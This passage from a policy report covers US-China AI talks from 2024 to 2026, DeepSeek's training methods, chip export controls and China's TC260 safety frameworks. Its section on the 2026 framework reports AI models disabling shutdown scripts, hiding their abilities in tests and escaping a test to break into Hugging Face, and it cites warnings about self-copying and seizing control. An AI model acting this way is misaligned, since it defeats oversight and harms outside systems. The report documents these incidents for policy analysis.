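Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, two weeks after Bletchley. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) counts the promise of AI talks among the summit's three major agreements, alongside restored military contacts and action on the chemicals used to make fentanyl. The leaders wanted government experts to meet about the risks of advanced AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and his foreign minister also seemed serious about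 an emergency line, a sort of "red phone" for AI. Such a line would have been a working channel, the third level. But the leaders left the details to their officials, who took six months to meet and had no settled agenda when they did.

### Geneva, 14 May 2024

About nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024). Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Elizabeth Kelly led a long presentation on evaluating and monitoring AI systems. She directed the US AI Safety Institute, a part of the Commerce Department that tested advanced models. The Americans also wanted to learn how Chinese officials planned their regulations and judged which risks were serious.

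Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants. Military AI was probably one subject among several, since Bloomberg reports that both sides discussed the danger of a nuclear war started by a computer. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the meeting as focused on military applications, but the delegations and the official accounts don't fit that description well.

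The governments issued separate accounts, called readouts. The American one is the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024). Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the Chinese one.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of the talks | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Kind of AI wanted | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "Beneficial, safe, and fair" |
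| International rules | A global consensus built on the American principles | A leading role for the United Nations |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the leaders agreed at Woodside |

The only common finding in the Chinese readout is that AI offers both opportunities and risks. The American readout did not specify what misuse it meant, though Bloomberg's sources mentioned possible human rights violations. Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later wrote that the two sides had also identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. They did not publish a list of these areas, so outsiders could not use one to judge the next meeting.

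The title of the Chinese readout calls the Geneva talks the "first meeting" (首次会议) of an intergovernmental dialogue, which implies that Beijing expected more meetings. A week later, two American officials told Bloomberg that no follow-up was scheduled. There is no public record of a second round under Biden, and The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) refers to a "two-year halt" in official engagement on AI safety.

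### Why Geneva led nowhere

The American accounts became gloomier with time. In May 2024, Bloomberg's two officials called the conversations cordial and said that they had set the stage for more. In 2026, four people who had attended told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegation had arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese had dismissed runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and turned to export controls. Center remembers his counterparts as professional and courteous, but he told NPR that they had played for "geopolitical advantage" (WVIA, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, 2026). Officials have reason to sound hopeful about talks they are still running and to blame the other side once those talks have failed. Almost everything known about the discussion comes from Americans, so the Chinese readout is an important check on their story.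 It supports their account of the focus on export controls but does not confirm that the Chinese delegation dismissed severe risks.

Many Americans blame mismatched expertise. The Carnegie Endowment contrasts the American technical experts with the Chinese foreign policy specialists, and MacCarthy and Schonander make the same complaint. But the relevant Chinese agencies attended, even if they sent diplomats or generalists. The delegation included the CAC, which already supervised tests of Chinese chatbots, and the ministry that funds scientific research. The mismatch may have had more to do with who was in charge. A CAC engineer could not have usefully discussed testing if the foreign ministry had come to talk about something else.

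The two governments wanted different things from the meeting. Sheehan told Bloomberg that Washington saw the dialogue as a way to manage global AI risks, while Beijing saw it as part of managing its relationship with the United States. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese were "not as AGI-pilled" as the Americans, meaning less convinced that AGI was coming soon, and that they therefore found talk of losing control of such systems rather abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts this. He thinks Chinese technologists follow American research closely and that China's apparent lack of interest in AGI is partly a result of being behind.

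Export controls gave the Chinese delegation a practical reason to stay cautious. Sullivan believes that Beijing sees any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. The Carnegie Endowment reports that in 2024 the United States rejected a "chips for safety" deal that would have relaxed its controls in exchange for Chinese safety commitments. American officials also stressed that the talks would not lead to shared research. China could therefore expect neither chips nor much technical help, and any danger it acknowledged might be used to justify new restrictions. On the day of the talks, the United States announced that it would quadruple its tariff on Chinese electric vehicles.

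Jennifer Welch, a former China director at the National Security Council, read China's attendance despite the tariffs as a sign that it had its own worries about AI. She may be right, but Xi had also promised the talks, and his diplomats could hardly refuse to hold them.

Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre and once handled China policy at the White House, blames poor preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the Biden-era attempt "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", because the two sides had not agreed on an agenda or on what the meeting should achieve. Hass did not run the talks, but Center's account partly supports his. Center told NPR that the two sides met "to try and frame an agenda", which officials usually do before such a meeting.

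The American election in November 2024 gave Beijing another reason to wait, because a new president could drop whatever Biden's officials agreed. This helps explain why there was no second round that autumn, and it largely explains the silence after January 2025. It does not explain why seven hours of talks in May produced no joint text, or why China agreed to the Lima statement eleven days after the election, when Biden had only two months left in office. Better preparation could have produced an agenda and perhaps a second meeting, but the disagreement over chips would have remained. That disagreement is the explanation with the best support from both sides.

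### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two governments had more success at the UN General Assembly, where neither had to concede anything to the other. On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted without a vote an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, which more than 110 countries, including China, co-sponsored. On 1 July the Assembly adopted, also without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored.

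A Project Syndicate commentary treats the two countries' diplomacy in these months largely as "lip service" to dialogue, meant to show the rest of the world that they were willing to talk. The resolutions are weak evidence against this view. They are not binding and do not cover military AI, and few governments would object to trustworthy systems or to training for poorer countries. Each sponsor was also competing for support in the developing world. But to co-sponsor each other's resolutions, diplomats from both countries had to accept wording that the other had drafted, only months after a period of almost no contact on the subject. The leaders mentioned the co-sponsorship in Lima as something to build on.

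### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for care in developing military AI, without defining what that meant. Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never jointly made the nuclear statement before, and The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that it was new for China.

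The nuclear sentence applies only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes the agreement as keeping AI out of nuclear "command and control", a much broader category that includes the sensors that detect an attack, the computers that interpret their signals and the networks that carry orders. If an AI system wrongly reported 200 incoming missiles and recommended a counterattack, a president with ten minutes to decide might approve it. This would respect the Lima principle because a human made the decision, even though a machine's error started the war. Since 2022, American policy has gone further, requiring human involvement in the steps that inform and carry out a president's decision, as well as in the decision itself.

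The statement does not set a minimum time for a human to decide or specify how much of a recommendation that person must be able to question. It does not restrict conventional weapons, though an AI-controlled drone could start a conflict that became nuclear. It does not bind Russia or any other nuclear power. It also does not cover the development of frontier models, so it leaves out most of the severe risks the Americans had wanted to discuss in Geneva.

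The agreement's narrowness helps explain why China could accept it. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country's restraint depended on the other's, since each had its own reasons to keep humans in charge. In terms of the two games described earlier, being careful was the better choice whatever the rival did. Biden and Xi therefore only had to say publicly what each already preferred, without solving a prisoner's dilemma or building the trust that an assurance game requires.

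The statement, which was about who decides to use nuclear weapons, also did not limit how many China could build. RSIS (2024), a Singapore research school, cites estimates of about 500 Chinese warheads and 3,708 American ones. China has long resisted negotiating limits while its stockpile is so much smaller, and in July 2024 it suspended separate arms control talks in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan.

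Even so, the agreement took more than a year to negotiate, according to Sullivan (2026) in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. If so, negotiations had begun by the time of the Woodside summit and continued through the disappointing talks in Geneva. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China also had to differ openly with a close partner. It is reasonable to see this as a small sacrifice and as some evidence that Beijing meant what it said.

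Later expert opinion is consistent with this. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, asked seven former American officials with experience of talks with China to rate 12 possible subjects for an AI safety dialogue. They gave only two subjects, nuclear risk and using AI to find and fix flaws in open-source software, a better than even chance of meaningful progress. The sample was very small and drawn from one former diplomat's professional contacts, and the officials already knew about Lima, which may have raised their estimate for nuclear risk.

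### Why nobody could check it

China and the United States did not agree on inspections, exchanges of data or even a definition of "human control". Verification would have been very difficult anyway. To learn whether a human makes the decision, an inspector would need access to the command system's software and procedures. These are among a military's most closely guarded secrets, because an enemy who understood the system could try to disable it. Even a successful inspection would show only how the system worked at the time, since an update could change it the next day. A military exercise might not reveal whether the officer at the console was judging each recommendation or approving them all within seconds.

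Kimmel gives an earlier example of the problem. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama pledged not to support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent" of helping their own companies. Neither side trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement did not last. The Lima statement is less likely to fail in the same way, because neither country has an obvious motive to break it. This makes verification less urgent, but it also limits the statement's value as a precedent for AI safety, since each side would have a strong reason to break a promise to delay a powerful new model.

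Sullivan called the Lima statement "a breaking of the seal", and it gave later officials a sentence to cite. Trump and Xi returned to the subject of human control of military AI in 2026. But the statement did not provide for another meeting or a body to continue the work. During the transition, Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, and he recalls that they did not seem particularly interested. The official talks lapsed when Biden left office in January 2025. Brookings and Tsinghua were already planning their next round for Munich in February, and the two had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

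## Chinese models and American chip controls, 2025 to 2026

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, an open-weight model that solved mathematics and programming problems about as well as o1, OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model. In 2023 Chinese researchers had estimated that Chinese models were two or three years behind the best American ones, but R1 appeared only four months after OpenAI first previewed o1. Investors around the world sold technology shares because they worried that cheap Chinese models could threaten companies such as Nvidia, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The evidence was not enough to conclude that China had caught up or that American chip controls had failed.

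### How DeepSeek built V3

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general model released in December 2024. V3 is a mixture of experts, like several of the giant Chinese models of 2021. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, explains in *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) that each expert layer has 256 specialised blocks and one shared block. The model scores the 256 blocks for each token, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and combines their outputs with that of the shared block.

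Mixture-of-experts models tend to overuse a few of their expert blocks, which wastes the others and the chips that hold them. To prevent this, DeepSeek slightly lowered an overloaded block's score after each training step and raised the scores of underused ones. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, V3's pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about ten times as many as GPT-3's. A dense model with the same total number of parameters would have needed 18 times as many operations as V3.

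DeepSeek trained its model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about eight weeks. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China after the export controls of October 2022, which restricted chips partly by how fast they exchange data with each other. The H800's links ran at less than half the speed of the H100's. This matters for a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek's, which relies heavily on these links because the blocks that process a single token sit on different chips. Epoch AI calculates that this traffic alone could have taken longer than the whole training run. DeepSeek's engineers had the chips calculate while data were in transit, and kept most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less time and memory. Epoch estimates that the chips still reached only about 23 per cent of their theoretical speed.

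### What $5.6 million paid for

The *Technical Report* calculates a cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It states that this excludes earlier research and trial runs. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of building a cluster. Because it covers only one training run, it is not comparable with an American company's annual spending, which covers the whole business.

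DeepSeek probably didn't invent its figure for V3's training cost. Epoch AI estimated the cost independently from the model's design and found DeepSeek's figure, if anything, high. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 had cost $294,000, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that this came on top of the cost of the base model. The two reported costs total about $5.9 million.

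### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from automatic scores. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded answers for a correct final result and for reasoning in the required format. Each answer's score was its reward minus the average of the 16 rewards, divided by their standard deviation.

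If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and four of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the reasoning in the right answers more likely and that in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

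DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no human examples of reasoning to imitate. During training, its accuracy on a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to correct its earlier steps. Its answers also mixed Chinese and English, which made them hard to read, so DeepSeek trained the final R1 with a few thousand readable examples, more reinforcement learning and a wider range of tasks.

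R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same competition, against 79.2 for o1. It did worse on graduate-level science (71.5 against 75.7) and much worse on short factual questions (30.1 against 47.0). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. Epoch AI counted o1 ahead on six of 11 tests and suspected that o1 was somewhat better overall, since developers tend to publish results that favour their own models.

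R1 cost users $2.20 per million output tokens, while o1 cost $60. Epoch attributes most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margin and DeepSeek's willingness to do without one. R1 was also free to download, and users had downloaded it 10.9 million times by September 2025. It was a reasoning model close to the frontier, and neither DeepSeek nor the US or Chinese government could now control it.

R1 was weak evidence that chip controls had failed. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until October 2023, so DeepSeek's success showed what good engineers could do under the first version of the controls, which was less strict than later ones.

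### The models of late 2026

The leading Chinese open-weight models in autumn 2026 include GLM-5.3, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that both can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business, and that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's earlier R1 model. The claim about R1 is surely an exaggeration, but the contrast with the newer models is useful. DeepSeek is now on its V4 series. Xiaomi, better known for its phones, said in September that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, just above GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The best American model scored 58.

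Alibaba offers some of its strongest Qwen models only through its own servers, so the gap between open and closed models doesn't exactly match the gap between Chinese and American models. In spring 2026, the first gap was still a fair estimate of the second. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max preview and the open Kimi K2.6 came out on the same day in April, and Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

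### How many months behind?

| Estimate | Models | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight model on each day from January to May | Many tests combined | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Software, science, mathematics and cyber | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

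For its general estimate, Epoch AI (2026) took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better. It then averaged the intervals between the two dates. This test is generous, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5 per cent of statistical resamplings. A stricter test requires the open model to have the higher score. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, had scored 153.5, so by the stricter test K2.6 was at least five months behind at its release.

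The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model must attack by itself. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models of four months earlier and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. The main network exercise has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this exercise as a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when new, so the headline range of four to seven months understates DeepSeek's lag.

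Chinese developers had narrowed the gap, which AISI had measured at six to ten months for most of 2025. But AISI warned that nobody knew whether they could match the big jump in cyber skills made by two American models in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer result, from 16 October, that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap had widened again, though the April jump would be an obvious reason if it had.

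The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American institute whose director had presented on testing in Geneva, found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the lag on cyber at about four months, close to the result that Britain's AISI got for short tasks using different tests.

### What a lag in months leaves out

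Developers can differ greatly in resources even when one lags the other by only a few months. Epoch AI also publishes estimates of training compute, though its estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
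| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

On these figures, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with little more than a quarter of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 almost three years earlier. K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on about an eleventh of the compute. This impressive engineering helps explain why chip controls haven't left Chinese models years behind. But a developer with ten times the compute can run many more experiments and try a much bigger model when a new method works. A developer short of compute can usually follow within months but will find it much harder to go first.

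Public tests also hide differences in reliability. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 81. On CAISI's own unpublished software test, the scores were 42 and 78. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or the test's questions can leak into the training data. The three mathematics tests did not separate the models, because every model scored at least 95 per cent on each. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost half. It also notes that outside testers often use commercial hosts that may run poor copies of open models, which would make the gap look larger than it is. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

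The Chinese models are cheaper to run. AISI calculated that a long run on its network exercise cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A customer or a criminal may sensibly prefer the weaker V4-Pro at about a seventieth of the price of Opus. A model half a year behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

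### The controls, from October 2022 to November 2026

| Date | American decision | What Chinese companies could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on advanced chips and chipmaking machines | The H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Limits based on computing power for a chip's size | The H20, with much less computing power |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory; 140 more organisations on the Entity List | The H20 |
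| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Weaker chips, and chips rented abroad |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, with 15 per cent of the revenue for the US government | The H20 |
| December 2025 | Trump allows the H200 for approved buyers, with a 25 per cent share | The H200, under licence |
| November 2026 | Licence required for chips behind large rentals abroad | Smaller rentals |

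AI safety was never the official purpose of these rules. In 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified them in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* as a way to limit the modernisation of China's military. Its 2024 announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, added the aim of holding back China's AI itself.

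Each version of the rules closed a gap left by the previous one. The October 2023 rules judged chips by "performance density" instead of the speed of their links, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). This change ended legal sales of the H800, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to the memory that AI chips need, as Friedman and O'Casey (2024) explain in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*.

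The Trump administration was less consistent. It stopped H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again in July and then took a share of the revenue. In December it agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power. Chinese companies would not necessarily buy these chips, because Beijing was also trying to make them buy domestic ones. On 31 July 2025 the CAC, which would have to carry out an agreement on testing models, summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the H20 contained security risks.

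Renting was the largest remaining gap in the chip controls. Chinese companies couldn't buy the best Nvidia chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance a top customer of Oracle and Google. He said that Malaysia had added about as much data-centre capacity in a few years as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, much of it for Chinese companies.

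The rule of 16 November 2026 requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in China or its foreign subsidiary. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can apply to chips already in place if the data centre later starts serving such a customer. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. BIS claims that its 2023 rules already banned such rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) remarks that this will surprise many companies in the region.

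The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). V3's pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast, so a Chinese company could repeat it below the threshold in about five months. A run on the scale of Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 would take eight years, which is too long for a frontier model. BIS may still approve larger rentals, because it will consider applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

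### Training and serving

Training a model is a temporary job that needs thousands of closely connected chips. A company with half as many chips can take twice as long, train a smaller model or find a more efficient method, and Chinese developers have done all three. Serving users is continuous and takes more computation as use grows. On Epoch's assumptions, DeepSeek's R1 needs about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations to produce a 4,000-token answer. At 100 million such answers a day, DeepSeek would use as much computation every eight weeks as it used for all of V3's pre-training.

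In reinforcement learning, a model has to write answers before it can learn from them, and R1-Zero wrote more than five million. Chips that are good at producing text are therefore useful for training as well. This weakens the old argument for selling China the H20, a chip with little computing power but fast memory.

Open weights partly relieve the shortage, since foreign users supply their own hardware. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 chips, none of which a Chinese company could freely buy. The November rule is also less of an obstacle to serving models than to training them. The threshold applies to one data centre or a linked group, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A company could probably serve users from several small, unconnected sites, whereas a large training run needs its chips to work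 together.

### Chinese chips and smuggling

Chinese developers have trained large models on Huawei's chips since 2021, so the main question is how many good chips China can make. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler ran the controls, so he had an interest in showing that they worked, but the limits on chipmaking machines and memory make a shortage plausible. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei chips, met persistent technical problems, and returned to Nvidia for training but kept Huawei's chips for serving. That fits the difficulties Baidu had with the same family of chips in 2021.

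Smuggling is harder to measure, because successful smugglers leave few records. The most prominent case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible export violations and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. The case suggests that diversion could be substantial, but it is not enough to estimate a national total. Chinese companies also had less reason to smuggle chips while renting computing power seemed legal.

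### Copying the outputs of American models

A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written reasoning from its R1 model, to train six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, and the smaller models became much better at mathematics. Epoch AI thinks this explains why OpenAI might want to keep its models' reasoning secret.

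Companies routinely distil their own models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's models, which American developers forbid in their terms of use. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed only about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek.

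Outsiders can't check these accusations because the evidence is in the accusers' own logs. Both accusers also compete with the companies they accuse. But 16 million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek needed for its smaller models, so copying on that scale could matter a great deal. DeepSeek said in September 2025 that V3's training data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied adding such material deliberately.

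Copying can't fully explain R1, because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users and R1-Zero improved by having a program check its answers. How much copying contributed to later models is unknown. If it contributed a lot, the Chinese lag depends partly on access to American models, and American companies could lengthen the lag by guarding that access better.

### Leverage or containment

One argument for the chip controls is that they make AI development safer. An American developer with a six-month lead can spend three months testing a model and still release it first, while one with no lead will be tempted to skip the tests. The United States could also offer to loosen the controls in exchange for Chinese restraint.

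The American lead over Chinese models leaves some time for safety work, but not much. A delay as long as OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 would now use up most or all of the measured lead, and nothing requires companies to devote that time to safety. In 2024, the US government rejected a deal to trade chips for safety commitments. A year later, it gave up part of its leverage over the H200 chip in exchange for a share of the revenue.

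Many in Beijing see the same controls as containment, which would explain why the Chinese delegation in Geneva kept raising them. American conduct has made this view easy to believe. The chip limits apply to Chinese laboratories whether or not they test their models for dangerous capabilities, so the controls give them no reason to be careful. The Treasury is Washington's main voice on the dialogue, but it also directed the writing of the November rule with the National Security Council. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

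The containment reading does not fully explain Beijing's behaviour, because Beijing was still willing to talk as the controls tightened. Xi received Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule was due to take effect. Chip controls have not prevented meetings, but they are a much bigger obstacle to restraints that each side can check. To verify a limit on training, inspectors would have to learn which Chinese companies had which chips, and where. American officials need the same information to enforce the export controls, so China has a strong reason to withhold it while the controls remain.

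## How China has treated severe AI risks, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party called for a system of AI safety oversight. The call was one clause in the long resolution of the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets policy for several years, and it followed a demand for stronger cybersecurity. The clause used the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", so officials could read it as a call for tighter censorship, fewer accidents or both. It gave officials a task but put no duty on companies. Chinese officials have since written about severe risks in far more detail. By autumn 2026 they were drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, but they had not yet published a binding rule requiring developers to test for severe risks before release.

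### Three editions of one framework

The fullest official account of these dangers is a document that TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, has issued every September since 2024, during China's annual cybersecurity week. The first edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), lists loss of control last, just after changing attitudes to employment and having children. TC260 warned that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to "seize control from humans". It also warned that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training. The list also includes export restrictions by "certain countries", so American chip controls count as an AI safety risk.

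TC260 changed its treatment of severe risks a good deal in the next two editions, the second of which is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

| | September 2024 | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A possible future danger | Could follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence | Some models have reportedly disabled shutdown scripts, hidden their abilities in tests and broken into outside systems |
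| Open-weight models | Flaws in a base model spread to models built on it | Criminals can more easily train "malicious models" | Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy |
| Remedies added | Exclude weapons data from training; trace high-risk uses | Circuit breakers, "one-click control" and human final decisions | A risk management framework for agents; research on shared norms for catastrophic risks |

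The incidents in the 2026 edition come from industry reports, and TC260 does not name the companies in its summary. One closely resembles the July 2026 intrusion in which OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In the preface, TC260 adds that AI has begun to improve itself and that people should watch whether its development outpaces their ability to control it. The 2026 edition treats loss of control more seriously than the single sentence of 2024 did. But in its principles, TC260 still makes promoting AI development the "first priority" (第一要务), in the same long sentence that calls for norms on catastrophic risks.

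The frameworks are voluntary guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens the first edition to a toolbox. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare the second edition to the US government's voluntary risk framework of January 2023, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding rules much faster. TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards four months after the first edition, and its labelling standards were in force within a year. Ten days after the second edition, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, purpose and scale of use.

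Labelling is a form of content regulation, though, which the CAC had been doing for years. Standards have been slower to address severe risks. The 2025 national standard for approving chatbots dropped its predecessor's paragraph on deception, self-copying and biological weapons. Seven months earlier, the first framework had warned about self-copying and biological weapons, but not deception.

Some of the remedies are also weak. For open-weight models, the 2025 edition does little more than recommend assessing the flaws that spread from base models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying. A circuit breaker can't stop copies of these models that people have already downloaded.

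Sheehan and Singer think TC260 wrote its frameworks mainly for a Chinese audience, although the first two editions came with official English translations and TC260 presented the first as a way to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. If the frameworks were meant mainly to impress foreigners, they would be poor evidence of what China will do. TC260 published the 2025 edition at a domestic event, a week before the UN General Assembly, and Alibaba, Huawei and leading research laboratories helped to write it. The CAC's website also carried expert commentaries on it. One commentator, Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology, explained that the new principle of preventing loss of control is meant to guard against threats to human survival (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). A regulator would have had little reason to explain a purely diplomatic document to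 Chinese companies in those terms.

### What the leadership asked for

The concerns of TC260, a technical committee, matter much more if the leadership shares them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that in January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's seven top officials, warned an audience at Davos about unrestrained competition in AI. The following month, the leadership included AI in a revised national emergency plan, alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan sets out what government bodies should prepare for but does not regulate how companies develop models.

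TC260 followed in September 2025 with a guideline on responding to AI emergencies, which sorts incidents into four levels of severity. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* says the guideline lays procedural and institutional foundations but mentions frontier risks only briefly. This is a real gap, because an operator can switch off a chatbot that leaks private data and tell the regulator, but an agent that has copied itself onto other people's computers would need a response from organisations that had never heard of the original operator, some of them probably abroad.

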